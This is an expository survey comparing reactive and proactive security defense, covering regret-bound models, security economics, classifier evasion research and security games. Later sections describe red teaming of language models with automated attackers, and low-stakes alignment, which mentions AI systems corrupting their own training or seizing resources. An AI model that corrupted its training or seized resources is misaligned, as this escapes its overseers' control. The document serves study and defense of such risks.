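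More edges can greatly increase the number of rounds needed to guarantee a given ROA ratio, even though the number of edges enters Theorem 1 only through a logarithm. A budget spread over many entrances imposes only a small cost at each, so a given shortfall is a larger fraction of the total. Suppose 100 parallel edges lead to the target, each with an attack surface of 1. The highest cost that a fixed defense can guarantee is 1/100 of the budget. Theorem 1 with Freund and Schapire's constant guarantees a ratio of 1.1 only after about 11 million rounds. The coin-flip argument, with the attacker picking one of the 100 edges at random, shows that no reactive defense can guarantee that ratio before about 60,000 rounds. A defender may do much better against attackers who concentrate on a few edges, but the worst-case guarantee for a system with many entrances is of little practical use.

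### A cautious proactive defender

Theorem 1, like any regret bound of this kind, does not account for how attackers would have behaved against a different defense. This omission does not affect the guarantee for one important fixed defense.

Suppose a cautious proactive defender who knows the graph and the rewards chooses the minimax defense, the allocation that minimizes an attacker's maximum profit from any single attack. Let P be the maximum profit per attack against this defense. An attacker who knows the allocation can earn P in every round, and no attacker can earn more.

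Now take the attacks that actually occurred against the reactive defender. Whatever they were, they would have earned at most P per round against the cautious defender. Under Theorem 1, they earned at most the average regret on top of that. Therefore

average profit against Algorithm 1 ≤ P + average regret

This limit holds even against an attacker who would have made the best possible use of the cautious defender's allocation. On the two parallel edges, with a budget of 1 and a payoff of 1 per attack, the cautious defender splits the budget evenly and P is 0.5. With Freund and Schapire's constant, the reactive defender's average after 1,000 rounds is at most about 0.54, whatever the attacker does.

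The same reasoning works for ROA. If no single attack has an ROA above r against the cautious defender, then each attack's payoff is at most r times its cost. The total payoff of any sequence of attacks is then at most r times its total cost, so the sequence's ROA is also at most r. By Theorem 3, Algorithm 1 eventually limits the attacker's ROA to (1 + α)r. In the data center, the even split keeps the ROA at 1. After the change of units, Theorem 1 with Freund and Schapire's constant guarantees that Algorithm 1 will keep the ROA at or below 1.1 after about 14,000 rounds, even though the defender never learns what the web server or the database is worth to an attacker.

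Against an attacker who chooses edges by coin flip, the cautious defender does no better than the reactive one. An even split also imposes an average cost of 1/2, and only a defender who guessed in advance which edge would come up more often gains the extra 0.4√T.

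## Why an uncertain defender may do better to wait

The theorems compare the reactive defender with a proactive one who knows every edge, attack surface and reward before the first attack. Real proactive defenders have to guess what attackers want and know. Barth and colleagues give several examples in which a proactive defender who guesses wrong does much worse than a reactive one.

### Wrong guesses about attackers

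Suppose an attacker starts at the center of a star-shaped attack graph, with n edges leading to n leaves. All the edges have the same attack surface, and only one leaf has a reward. A proactive defender who doesn't know which leaf has the reward has no reason to favor any edge, and so splits the budget evenly. The edge to the valuable leaf then gets 1/n of the budget, so the attacker's ROA is n times what it would be against a defender who knew where the reward was.

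Algorithm 1 uses the attacker's choices to locate the reward. If the attacker always goes to the valuable leaf, the first attack costs the attacker nothing, but afterward the defender's whole budget is on the edge to that leaf. After 11 attacks, the attacker has paid full cost for ten, and the ROA is 1.1 times what an informed defender would have allowed.

Most defenders know something about what attackers want, but partial knowledge helps less than one might expect. Suppose there are ten leaves and the defender is 90% sure which one has the reward. The split with the lowest expected ROA puts half the budget on that leaf and divides the rest equally among the other nine. The ROA is then twice the informed defender's if the guess is right and 18 times if it is wrong, or 3.6 times on average. If the attacker keeps attacking the valuable leaf, Algorithm 1's ratio is below 3.6 after only two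 attacks.

A proactive defender may also know the rewards but misjudge whether attackers care about profit or ROA. If two edges lead to separate rewards of 1 and 10, each edge has an attack surface of 1, and the defender has a budget of 9, the best defenses are as follows.

| Fixed defense | Budget on the edge to reward 1 | Budget on the edge to reward 10 | Attacker's highest profit | Attacker's highest ROA |
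|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best against profit | 0 | 9 | 1 | unbounded |
| Best against ROA | 0.82 | 8.18 | 1.82 | 1.22 |

Barth and colleagues call the first defense disastrous against an attacker who cares about ROA, partly because any free attack has an infinite ROA, even if it earns only 1. Still, the defender must choose between the two allocations, whereas Algorithm 1 follows the same rule in both cases. In the long run, Algorithm 1 limits the attacker's average profit to about 1 and the overall ROA to about 1.22. An attacker who always picks the edge with the higher ROA ends up using the two edges about equally often, earning about 0.18 on one and 1.82 on the other, an average of 1.

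Defenders can also overestimate what attackers know. Suppose a software vendor finds five equally serious vulnerabilities by fuzzing (feeding a program malformed input until it fails). A proactive vendor would divide its repair effort equally among them. If attackers know about only one, four fifths of that effort stops no attacks, and a vendor who waited could put five times as much effort into the vulnerability that attackers use.

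Attackers may misjudge the defense as well. Barth and colleagues imagine an intruder who targets the human resources department, unaware that the sales department's customer database is poorly protected and would be more profitable to attack. A defender who plans for a perfectly informed attacker would move budget to the database, while a reactive defender would strengthen the protection of human resources. In practice, attackers leave most known vulnerabilities alone. But a vendor who can cheaply fix all five has little reason to wait.

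Waiting can also save resources when the defense uses a lot of them. *Resource-Competitive Algorithms* (Bender, Dani and colleagues, 2015) surveys methods whose resource use rises only with the attacker's. In its main example, two battery-powered devices exchange a message by radio while an attacker jams the channel. Sending, listening or jamming for one time slot uses one unit of energy.

In a simplified version, each device uses the channel in a few hundred randomly chosen slots out of every 10,000. The sender and receiver will probably share at least one unjammed slot unless the attacker jams more than half the slots, which costs over 5,000 units. The full method also handles forged replies, and lengthens the exchange only if the jamming continues. If the attacker spends T, each device's expected cost grows roughly as T^0.62, and it stays small without jamming. These devices can wait for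 evidence of an attack, however, because a late message does them no lasting harm.

### The iterated weakest link

In Barth and colleagues' model, a defender can never close an edge. Böhme and Moore (2010) also found advantages in waiting, but in their economic model, the iterated weakest link, each defense stops one threat completely. They first presented the model in 2009.

The defender owns an asset worth $1 million that earns 5% per round and faces 25 threats. The defender knows the price of each defense but can only estimate what each attack would cost the attacker. These estimates rise from $15,000 to $39,000 in steps of $1,000. The attacker knows the true costs, always uses the cheapest attack still available, and does not attack if none is profitable. Each successful attack costs the defender $25,000.

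The parameter σ measures how far the true costs may differ from the estimates. At σ = 0, the defender knows exactly which attacks are worthwhile and stops them all with 11 defenses. That number is consistent with attackers gaining what the defender loses, since 11 of the attacks cost $25,000 or less. At σ = 1, threats with similar estimates can have true costs in a different order. After defending against threats 1 and 2, the defender may find that the cheapest remaining attack is threat 4 instead of threat 3.

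Böhme and Moore compare a defender who can invest only once, at the start, with one who can invest in stages, adding defenses after seeing attacks. They measure the return on security spending, meaning the net savings as a percentage of the money spent.

| σ | Investment | Defenses bought at the start | Rounds with an attack | Return on security spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Once | 11 | 0% | 51.5% |
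| 0 | In stages | 11 | 0% | 51.5% |
| 1 | Once | 12 | 2.4% | 31.2% |
| 1 | In stages | 9 | 6.1% | 52.8% |
| 4 | Once | 0 | 100% | none |
| 4 | In stages | 7 | 15.7% | 35.2% |
| 8 | Once | 0 | 100% | none |
| 8 | In stages | 3 | 32.7% | 18.9% |

At σ = 1, the one-time defender buys a twelfth defense in case some of the estimates are wrong. The staged defender starts with nine and adds more only when attacks show they are needed. The staged defender suffers more attacks and loses about $925 more to them per round, but saves more than that on defenses. The return is slightly higher than with perfect knowledge, probably because some attacks are more expensive to carry out than expected and the defender never has to pay to stop them.

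At σ = 4, the one-time defender buys no defenses. An incomplete set may save nothing, because the attacker needs only one cheap attack, and covering nearly every threat costs too much. The staged defender still buys seven defenses at the start. This early investment is worthwhile because the defender can close the remaining gaps as attacks reveal them.

Böhme and Moore therefore recommend mixing proactive and reactive investment. Even at σ = 8, their staged defender buys three defenses before any attack, whereas Algorithm 1 would spend nothing. In their model, the defender does better to close the threats most likely to be cheap for attackers and wait for evidence about the others.

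Their real-world example is payment-card fraud in Britain. When banks replaced signatures with PINs, they correctly expected shop fraud and domestic losses from stolen cards to fall, but they didn't foresee how quickly criminals would adapt. Criminals continued to clone British cards and used them at foreign cash machines that lacked the new protection. Fraud without a physical card, such as in online purchases, also rose far more than the banks had forecast, and many responded by introducing PIN readers for online transactions.

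This fits the model, in which attackers move from one weak link to the next. It doesn't show that waiting saved the banks money, because Böhme and Moore don't compare the banks' losses with the cost of protecting online payments earlier.

### Sunk costs and harm to others

Barth and colleagues assume that a defender can move the budget without penalty. Böhme and Moore also consider sunk costs, which a defender cannot recover when upgrading a defense later. If a bank installs card readers and must replace them after the next wave of fraud, it pays for both sets. The risk of paying twice makes early investment more attractive, and at moderate levels of uncertainty the staged defender buys more defenses at the start.

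A defender can also try to reduce the uncertainty before attacks begin. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) extends the iterated weakest link model to include security work during software development, which can reveal weaknesses before release. In Böhme and Moore's figures, reducing σ from 4 to 1 raises the staged defender's return from 35.2% to 52.8%. Analysis that raised the return this much could justify a considerable expense, even for a defender who intended to react later.

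The returns in the model include only the defender's own costs. An organization that tolerates some intrusions may save money while criminals use its computers to send spam or attack others. Böhme and Moore acknowledge this and suggest that governments may need to compensate for it.

*Voluntary Investment, Mandatory Minimums, or Cyber Insurance* (Hastings and Sethumadhavan, 2025) simulates 5,000 organizations, 50 ransomware groups and 200 insurers. In each round, an organization estimates its risk partly from how many organizations paid ransoms in the previous round. It then invests in security, buys insurance or does nothing, whichever minimizes its expected loss. Most do nothing, and in all 100 runs the organizations end with no money. Requiring them to spend at least 1% of their wealth on security each round does not prevent this, but a 2% minimum leaves them better off.

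The 2% rule works by discouraging attackers. Attackers in the simulation cannot see how well a particular organization is protected, so they decide whether to attack based on an estimate of average protection. According to the paper's formulas, attacks stop being profitable once the average organization can repel more than about 54% of them. A rule that applies to every organization can push the average past that level, whereas a single organization can hardly affect the average and has little reason to pay for everyone else's safety.

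The simulation may exaggerate the advantage of compulsory spending. Its organizations minimize only their expected loss in the next round, although some of their security spending lasts longer. Böhme and Moore's staged defender, by contrast, plans over many rounds. Hastings and Sethumadhavan also admit that real organizations do not lose everything to ransomware. But the mechanism does not depend on these details. If each organization saves money by waiting, attackers may keep finding enough weak targets to stay in business.

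Making companies pay for all the harm they cause would not necessarily correct this. Lam (2015), in *Attack-Deterring and Damage-Control Investments in Cybersecurity*, studies a market in which both a software vendor and its customers can invest in security. In this market, a vendor liable for all damage spends too little on deterring attacks and too much on controlling damage afterwards. Lam concludes that a well-chosen minimum standard combined with partial liability can produce the efficient outcome.

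### Dividing a budget between prevention and recovery

The balance between deterring attacks and controlling damage also matters within a single organization. In *Preventive-Reactive Defense Tradeoffs in Resource Allocation Contests*, Paarporn and Xu calculate how a defender should divide a budget between preventing intrusions and recovering from them. They call recovery "reactive", but in their model the defender sets both amounts before the attack and never sees which computers the attacker has compromised. Their results therefore apply to preparing for successful attacks rather than learning from them.

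For a single computer,

expected cost = Y / (Y + P) × v × (1 + ε / (δ + R))

where Y is the attacker's resources, P is the spending on prevention, R is the spending on recovery and v is the computer's value. The fraction Y / (Y + P) is the chance that the attack succeeds. The expression in parentheses is the expected recovery time, which depends on the existing recovery resources, δ, and on a constant, ε, that measures how much a lack of resources slows recovery.

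If v, ε, δ and the defender's budget all equal 1, the solution is as follows.

| Attacker's resources | Share of budget for recovery | Chance that the attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 50% |
| 3 | 45% | 84% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% |

Against a strong attacker, prevention reduces the chance of compromise so little that the money is better spent on shortening recovery. In other settings, recovery is worth funding even against weak attackers. In Paarporn and Xu's example with three computers, the best share of the budget for recovery starts at about 25% when the attacker has almost no resources.

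Spending everything on recovery makes sense only if the defender can repair the damage. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models AI agents that can take irreversible actions, such as sending a payment, and concludes that only prevention before deployment can reduce the risk of those actions.

*Optimizing Preventive and Reactive Defense Resource Allocation with Uncertain Sensor Signals* (Shojaeighadikolaei, Xu and Paarporn, 2025) models a defender who sees signals from imperfect detectors before deciding where to spend the recovery budget. The signals indicate which computers the attacker may have compromised. In this model, better detectors make it worthwhile to shift money from recovery to prevention, because a defender who knows where recovery is needed can do it with less.

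The paper's argument for this result is partly informal, but numerical calculations with a budget of 10 show the same pattern. The model also keeps the attacker's allocation fixed, so it does not cover how attackers would respond to the change in spending. In an example with two computers and perfect detectors, detection reduces costs most when one computer has only about a 10% chance of compromise. Without a detector, the defender would probably neglect that computer.

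## The case for anticipating attacks on machine learning

A spam filter is a classifier, a program that learns from examples to sort inputs into classes, in this case spam and legitimate mail. A spammer can defeat the filter without breaking into it, by writing a message that it puts in the wrong class. Many researchers who study such attacks think designers should look for them before deploying a system. Battista Biggio, Giorgio Fumera and Fabio Roli, of the University of Cagliari in Italy, set out this view in detail in 2013 and 2014.

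### The reactive and proactive cycles

Roli, Biggio and Fumera (2013), in *Pattern Recognition Systems under Attack*, describe two cycles of four steps each.

| Step | Reactive cycle | Proactive cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The attacker studies the system | The designer models a likely attacker |
| 2 | The attacker devises an attack | The designer simulates the attack |
| 3 | The designer analyzes the attack | The designer measures the damage |
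| 4 | The designer develops a countermeasure | The designer develops a countermeasure if the damage is serious |

Suppose a spammer notices that a filter penalizes the word "cheap" and starts writing "che4p". In the reactive cycle, the designer collects the new spam and retrains the filter, which learns to penalize "che4p" as well. The spammer then tries another spelling. In the proactive cycle, the designer misspells the penalized words before releasing the filter and sees how much spam gets through. If too much does, the designer might make the filter recognize approximate spellings and test it again.

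In Barth and colleagues' model, the reactive defender reallocates a budget, while the reactive designer of a classifier retrains it or gives it new features, which are the properties of an input that the classifier takes into account.

### Image spam

The Cagliari researchers' main example of a reactive contest is image spam. In the mid-2000s, spammers began putting their messages into attached pictures, which text filters could not read. Retraining the filters on the new spam would have achieved little, so designers had to build new tools. Some tools extracted the text from suspicious pictures with character-recognition software and passed it to an ordinary filter. Others recorded signatures of known spam pictures and blocked copies.

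Spammers responded by adding random noise to the pictures. The noise confused the character-recognition software and made every copy slightly different, so the signatures no longer matched. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of research on attacks against machine learning, points out that the noise resembled the distortions websites use in CAPTCHAs to keep out spammers' programs. Researchers then trained classifiers on visual features that distinguish spam pictures from photographs and other legitimate images.

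Image spam peaked in 2006 and 2007 and later declined. Roli and colleagues say the cause of the decline is debatable. The new classifiers may have deterred spammers, or the images may have taken too much time to generate and too much bandwidth to send. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, add that spammers could have imitated legitimate images next. That would have required more colors and elements, and therefore larger files that needed even more bandwidth.

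The story shows that attackers can get around a defense by changing the kind of input they send. It is weaker evidence that reacting fails, because every countermeasure came after an attack and the spam declined anyway. If it declined because of cost, the outcome fits the model of Barth and colleagues. A designer who had tested the character-recognition filters in advance might well have thought of adding noise to the pictures, but the original switch from text to pictures would have been harder to foresee.

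### Three arguments for anticipating attacks

Designers usually estimate a classifier's accuracy by training it on part of their data and testing it on the rest. The estimate is reliable only if future inputs come from the same distribution as the data, an assumption called stationarity. Attackers violate this assumption because they choose their inputs after studying the classifier. In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014) conclude that designers cannot predict how many attacks a classifier will face, or what kinds, and should instead simulate a range of possible attacks.

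This is a good reason to distrust ordinary accuracy tests, but it does not undermine the theorems of Barth and colleagues, which hold for any sequence of attacks.

A second argument is that a designer who only reacts cannot stop an attack nobody has seen before. Barth and colleagues accept this but consider the loss limited. The Cagliari researchers argue that reacting alone leaves the system open to every new kind of attack.

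The third argument is that if the designer has already dealt with the easy attacks, an attacker needs more time, skill and resources to find one that works. Each turn of the reactive cycle then takes longer, and the system needs less frequent supervision. Roli and colleagues infer this delay from the attacker's extra effort, but do not measure it. Even a short delay could be valuable to a designer who needs weeks to build a countermeasure. Whether the delay justifies the expense of anticipating attacks depends on how many of those attacks would ever have occurred.

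### What-if analysis

What-if analysis means simulating attacks on a system before deploying it. It is part of security by design, the principle that designers should make a system secure from the start and not depend on keeping its workings secret. Before 2014, researchers usually invented a separate procedure for each application. Biggio and colleagues proposed a general one, which begins with three sets of assumptions about the attacker.

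- **Goal.** The attacker may want the classifier to accept malicious inputs, to make so many errors that nobody can use it, or to reveal confidential information. The attack may be aimed at one particular input, such as a single email, or at as many as possible.
- **Knowledge.** The attacker may know the training data, the features, the learning algorithm or the exact parameters of the trained classifier. The attacker may also be able to submit inputs and see how the classifier labels them.
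- **Capability.** The attacker may be able to tamper with the training data or only with inputs to the finished classifier. There are also limits on what the attacker can change. Someone who disguises a malicious program, for instance, must keep it working.

The designer uses these assumptions to work out the attack that best serves the attacker's goal. They then generate examples of it, add them to the test or training data, and measure how well the classifier performs. Repeating the test with increasingly strong attacks shows whether performance declines gradually or collapses. Biggio and Roli stress that a classifier with the highest accuracy in ordinary tests may be among the first to fail under attack.

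A cautious designer assumes that the attacker knows everything about the classifier, much as Barth and colleagues let the attacker see the defender's budget in their 2010 model. However, what-if analysis also assumes that the attacker rationally pursues a known goal, which the reactive defender in that model does not need to assume.

### How a simulation changed the choice of a spam filter

One of the experiments by Biggio and colleagues shows how a simulation can affect a design decision. It uses filters that give each word a weight, positive if the word suggests spam and negative if it suggests legitimate mail. To classify a message, such a filter adds up the weights of the words it contains:

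score = constant + the sum of the weights of the words present

A spam filter that scores a message by adding up the weights of its words treats the message as spam unless the score is below zero. A spammer who knows the weights can lower the score by misspelling words with positive weights or inserting words with negative ones. The best strategy is to start with the words that have the largest weights, positive or negative.

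As an invented example, suppose a message contains four suspicious words and two filters weight them as follows.

| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| "cheap" | 5 | 2 |
| "pills" | 1 | 2 |
| "offer" | 1 | 2 |
| "click" | 1 | 2 |
| Constant | −4 | −4 |
| Score of the message | 4 | 4 |
| Misspellings needed to get through | 1 | 3 |

Both filters give the original message the same score, so a test on ordinary spam would not distinguish them. But misspelling "cheap" alone gets the message past filter A, while filter B still catches it after any two misspellings.

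Biggio and colleagues compared eight spam filters, using two learning algorithms, logistic regression and the support vector machine, each with vocabularies of 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 and 20,000 words. They trained the filters on the first 10,000 of 20,000 emails from a public collection and tested them on the rest. They measured how much spam each filter caught while misclassifying no more than 10% of legitimate mail. They then simulated a spammer who knew every weight and could change a limited number of words in each message.

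Without an attack, all eight filters performed about equally well, so a designer could have picked any of them. Under attack, the logistic-regression filter with 20,000 words was clearly the best, however many words the spammer could change, and Biggio and colleagues therefore recommend it. Its advantage may come from a more even spread of weights. Biggio and Roli describe earlier work that tried to make filters harder to evade by spreading weights more evenly.

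Even so, every filter failed completely once the spammer could change 30 to 50 words per message. The simulation showed which filter took the most work to evade, which is the benefit claimed in the argument about delay, but a determined spammer could still evade all of them. It also considered only changes to words, and a spammer who put the same words in a picture would have avoided all eight filters.

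In another experiment, Biggio and colleagues tested the common belief that an impostor would have to fake both the face and the fingerprint to fool a system that checks both. With settings that admitted 90% of genuine users, the simulated system normally admitted one impostor in a thousand. It admitted about 10% of impostors who had a perfect copy of the victim's face, and about 70% of those who had a perfect copy of the fingerprint. A designer would want to know this before anyone attacked the system. But Biggio and colleagues acknowledge that assuming perfect copies may be too pessimistic, and a designer who took the figures literally might pay for protection against forgeries that nobody can make.

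### Attacks the designer does not imagine

What-if analysis covers only the attacks that a designer thinks of. Biggio and Roli call the rest "unknown unknowns" and regard them as the real threat in many security problems. They suggest training classifiers to recognize unfamiliar inputs and refer them to a person.

A designer may also anticipate the right kind of attack but simulate a weak version of it. Biggio and Roli recount how Šrndić and Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files in 2013 and attacked it themselves. Their most aggressive strategy got only 0.025% of the malicious files past a version with a nonlinear classifier. They could not explain this rigorously, but suspected that the classifier's complicated transformation of the data made it hard for an attacker to work out what to change.

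Biggio, Roli and others then tried a stronger attack. They evaded nonlinear classifiers by using the gradient, which shows how to change an input to lower the classifier's maliciousness score fastest. They also showed that an attacker who does not know the exact classifier can train a substitute, design attacks against it, and expect many of them to work on the original. Šrndić and Laskov later used the same method to show that PDF detectors like theirs were vulnerable after all. The stronger simulation corrected the earlier result, but a designer who had stopped after the first test would have released the detector with unjustified confidence.

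Real attackers may also have goals other than those the designer assumes. Biggio and Roli note that attackers are not playing a board game with fixed rules. They suggest watching real attacks to check the designer's assumptions, thus using reactive evidence to improve the proactive model.

Preparing for an attack can make a system perform worse if the attack never comes. Biggio and colleagues compared two settings for a system that learns what normal network traffic looks like and raises an alarm when it sees anything else. The first setting was slightly more accurate without attacks, but it became the worse of the two once attackers had supplied about 1% of the training data. The second hardly deteriorated until they had supplied over 30%. Biggio and colleagues recommend the second setting. The loss of accuracy seems small here, but it can be larger in other systems. Biggio and Roli describe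 classifiers that reject any input too different from the training data, which stops some attacks but also turns away more legitimate inputs.

Finally, Biggio and colleagues treat the design of secure classifiers as an unsolved problem, separate from finding weaknesses. Their procedure may suggest a countermeasure, such as adding the simulated attacks to the training data, but it doesn't guarantee a good one. A designer who finds a serious weakness and has no remedy can still decide not to deploy the system, an option that a purely reactive designer loses.

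### Combining the two approaches

Roli and colleagues present the proactive cycle as a complement to the reactive one. *Pattern recognition systems under attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2014), a longer paper on design problems, also calls for designers to use both.

Biggio and colleagues knew of the 2010 result by Barth and colleagues when they wrote their 2014 chapter on support vector machines. Benjamin Rubinstein helped write both works. In the chapter, Biggio and colleagues write that security guidelines traditionally favor a proactive approach, and add in a footnote that online learning can make reactive approaches competitive "in certain abstract models". They do not discuss whether those models describe classifiers.

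*Wild Patterns* gives the result more weight. Citing the journal version, Biggio and Roli write that in some applications reacting may be more convenient and effective than a purely proactive approach. They recommend detecting new attacks quickly, retraining classifiers often and having experts check the classifiers' decisions. They also recommend honeypots, deliberately vulnerable services that collect samples of spam and malicious software so that defenders can learn from attacks without suffering the damage.

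The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. Barth and colleagues compare a reactive defender with a fixed proactive one, whereas the Cagliari researchers recommend anticipating attacks before deployment and continuing to respond to them afterwards, much like Böhme and Moore's staged defender. A reactive defender may still suffer less by starting from a good guess, so the theorems do not show that anticipating attacks is a waste.

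### Testing language models before release

In 2025 and 2026, the most prominent form of proactive defense is red teaming, in which people or programs attack a system on its owner's behalf. Companies that develop large language models, the systems behind chatbots, employ testers who try to make a new model produce harmful material or ignore its restrictions. They also use automated attackers, often other language models, which generate many attempts, keep those that come closest to succeeding and vary them. People are better able to invent new kinds of attack, while programs can search more thoroughly for variants of a known one.

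Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" to carry out and document adversarial testing. The same article requires them to track and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures, so the law has both proactive and reactive elements.

Red teaming follows the steps of what-if analysis, but its results are harder to interpret. For a spam filter that adds up word weights, Biggio and colleagues could calculate the most damaging change to each message. No one can do this for a large language model, which accepts almost any text. When testers find no successful attack, the model may be secure, or they may have missed the wording that would work. Far more people can look for that wording after release, so some researchers now study how quickly a developer can adapt a safeguard after seeing a few examples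 of a new attack.

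## Can the defender survive, observe and answer attacks in time?

To benefit from learning, a reactive defender must survive the early attacks, see how the attackers got in, and move the budget cheaply and quickly enough to help against later attacks. Barth and colleagues say that survival and a movable, or "liquid", budget are sufficient for their result. They assume the other conditions in the rules of their game, including that the defender sees how the attackers got in.

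### Surviving the first attacks

A reactive defender leaves unknown edges undefended, so the first attack through each one meets no resistance. This one-time loss becomes negligible only when averaged over many rounds.

Suppose a firm has a budget of 300 and two entrances, and each successful attack earns the attacker 100 and costs the firm 100. If the firm splits its budget evenly, every attack costs the attacker 150, so a profit-seeking attacker would stay away. A firm that uses Algorithm 1 reaches the same split only after losing 100 through one entrance and then 100 through the other. Averaged over 1,000 rounds, the loss is only 0.2 per round, but a firm with reserves of 150 would have gone bankrupt in round 2.

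The theorems cannot account for this bankruptcy because they compare two defenders who suffer the same completed attacks. They therefore leave out any attacks that the proactive defender would have prevented.

A small risk of ruin also adds up if new routes keep appearing. If each new route has a 1% chance of destroying the firm, the firm has about a 37% chance of surviving a hundred of them.

Barth and colleagues recommend reactive defense only for the parts of an enterprise where no loss is catastrophic and the budget is liquid. They have in mind losses such as stolen credit card numbers, which they call "regrettable but not business-ending". A firm could follow this advice by protecting its backups in advance and adjusting the rest of its spending in response to attacks. But it would first have to work out where an attack could ruin it, which requires the kind of analysis that proactive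 defenders recommend.

### Low-stakes decisions in AI alignment

Research on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend, uses a similar condition. *Low-Stakes Alignment* (Christiano, 2021) calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of an AI system's decisions and only about its average behavior over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. The definition excludes situations in which a system could quickly corrupt its own training or seize resources from people.

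In such a situation, developers can train the system on the decisions that come up and do not have to anticipate difficult ones. When circumstances change, the system may behave badly for a while, but retraining corrects it before the damage becomes serious.

Christiano also gives a formal version, which he compares to a regret bound. Let ρ be the most that any single decision can cost, and let k be the delay, in decisions, before the system can learn from a given decision. Over T decisions, the goal is to fall short of a well-behaved system by a total of the order of

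ρ × k × √T

The average shortfall per decision is then on the order of ρk/√T. With a delay of k = 10 decisions, it falls to about 0.01ρ after T = 1,000,000 decisions. If a single decision can destroy everything of value, ρ is as large as the total at stake, so the bound gives no useful guarantee.

Christiano's ρ measures each decision by its expected effect on everything that follows, assuming the system behaves well from then on. A decision that gives someone a decisive advantage years later therefore counts in full when the system makes it. Christiano admits that developers cannot calculate these effects exactly. The √T rate has also been proved only for convex problems, in which a learner cannot get stuck at a poor solution, and neural network training is not convex. He still expects something similar to hold, partly because difficulties in training would hold back well-behaved and badly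 behaved models alike.

He does not consider low-stakes situations safe. If people cannot understand what an AI system is doing, the world could deteriorate through thousands of small changes, none of which looks alarming. Developers would survive each mistake without recognizing it, so they could not learn from it.

A later comment on the post argues that existing techniques have largely solved the low-stakes problem, and that many AI risk scenarios now involve abrupt and irreversible change. If the comment is right, most of the remaining danger is in cases where Barth and colleagues concede that reactive defense works badly.

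### Seeing only part of an attack

Barth and colleagues advise security officers to buy monitoring tools that detect and analyze attacks. These tools often miss part of the attacker's path, but research on security games shows what a defender can still guarantee with less information.

In these games, a defender has too few patrols to cover every target. The defender chooses how often to cover each one, and an attacker studies this schedule and picks the target with the best expected payoff. The US Coast Guard and the Federal Air Marshals Service use algorithms based on such games.

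In *Commitment Without Regrets*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues consider a defender who faces a series of different attackers. The defender knows which types of attacker exist and what each type wants, but not the order in which they will arrive. If the defender learns the attacker's type after each attack, total regret grows in proportion to √T. Knowing the type lets the defender calculate which target that attacker would have chosen under any other schedule.

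The defender often sees only which target the attacker chose. A ranger who finds a snare by the river may not know whether an ivory hunter or a meat hunter set it. Balcan and colleagues therefore have the defender run tests to learn which type of attacker is active. A well-chosen patrol schedule might lead ivory hunters to the river and meat hunters to the forest, so that the location of the next attack reveals the attacker's type.

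The tests slow learning down. The defender divides the T rounds into Z blocks and uses a few randomly chosen rounds in each block for tests. At the end of the block, an ordinary online-learning rule uses the results to set the schedule for the next one. The tests add regret proportional to Z. Because the defender updates the schedule only Z times, learning adds regret of the order of T/√Z. The two amounts balance when Z is about T^(2/3), and total regret then also grows in proportion to T^(2/3). After a million rounds, ignoring constants, the average regret is about 0.01 per round, compared with 0.001 at the √T rate.

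Both guarantees require a limited list of attacker types. Balcan and colleagues prove that without one, a defender may do badly forever, even if every attack reveals the attacker's type. In their example, the defender divides one guard's time between two valuable targets, and a third target is worthless to the defender. Each attacker goes to the worthless target only if this division falls within a certain interval. Each new attacker's interval is one half of the previous attacker's, chosen by a coin toss.

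The defender can only guess the correct half each time, so it loses half the rounds on average. In hindsight, though, a division inside the last and smallest interval would have diverted every attacker. Barth and colleagues don't need a list of attackers because they keep the attacks fixed when comparing defenses, whereas Balcan and colleagues take into account how each attacker would have responded to a different schedule.

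Xu, Tran-Thanh and Jennings (2016), in *Playing Repeated Security Games with No Prior Knowledge*, also keep the attacks fixed. Their defender starts out knowing nothing about the attackers or the value of the targets, and observes only the targets it patrols. Its regret still grows in proportion to √T.

Their method keeps a running estimate of the value of patrolling each target. In most rounds, it adds random noise to the estimates and sends patrols where the totals are highest. Occasionally it picks a patrol at random so that no target goes unexamined for long. When a patrol catches an attack at a rarely visited target, the method gives that observation extra weight to make up for attacks that patrols probably missed there.

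Xu and colleagues simulated a defender with 10 patrols and 100 targets over 1,000 rounds against five kinds of attacker. Average regret fell against all five. An earlier method without the random patrols failed to converge against two, including an attacker who always chose the best response to the defender's past behavior.

The guarantee requires that attackers choose their targets without seeing the current round's patrols. In the 2010 model the attacker can see the current budget, but this would not work for a defender with partial information, because an attacker who knew where the patrols were would avoid them and the defender would never see an attack.

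### Attacks that the defender notices late or never

A stolen password may be useful for months before anyone notices the theft. In *When to Reset Your Keys*, Zheng, Shroff and Mohapatra study how often a defender facing this risk should replace passwords or encryption keys. Replacing them more often takes more resources but gives an intruder less time.

In their model, the attacker starts again after every replacement and needs a random amount of time to succeed. At the next replacement, the defender learns whether and when the attacker broke in. The defender learns more from a long interval than from a short one. If a defender waits 30 days and finds that the attacker broke in on day 12, the defender knows that a 7-day interval would have been safe. After a 7-day interval without a break-in, the defender does not know what would have happened by day 30.

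Zheng and colleagues use this fact by repeatedly trying the longest interval still under consideration and discarding intervals that perform badly. With a fixed list of possible intervals, regret grows in proportion to log T. This is much slower than √T because the attack times come from an unchanging distribution rather than an opponent who adapts. If the interval can have any length within a range, regret grows in proportion to T^(2/3).

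The defender also needs to observe many break-ins, so a small firm could not learn this way. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a large online service could pool information from its users, and cite an old figure of about 600,000 compromised Facebook logins a day.

| Work | What the defender sees | Attackers | Growth of total regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barth and colleagues | The whole path | Any sequence, with the current budget visible | √T |
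| Balcan and colleagues | The attacker's type | Known types in any order | √T |
| Balcan and colleagues | The target attacked | Known types in an order fixed beforehand | T^(2/3) |
| Xu and colleagues | Attacks on patrolled targets | Any sequence, with the current patrols hidden | √T |
| Zheng and colleagues, fixed list of intervals | Break-ins, at the next replacement | Attack times from one unknown distribution | log T |
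| Zheng and colleagues, any interval in a range | Break-ins, at the next replacement | Attack times from one unknown distribution | T^(2/3) |

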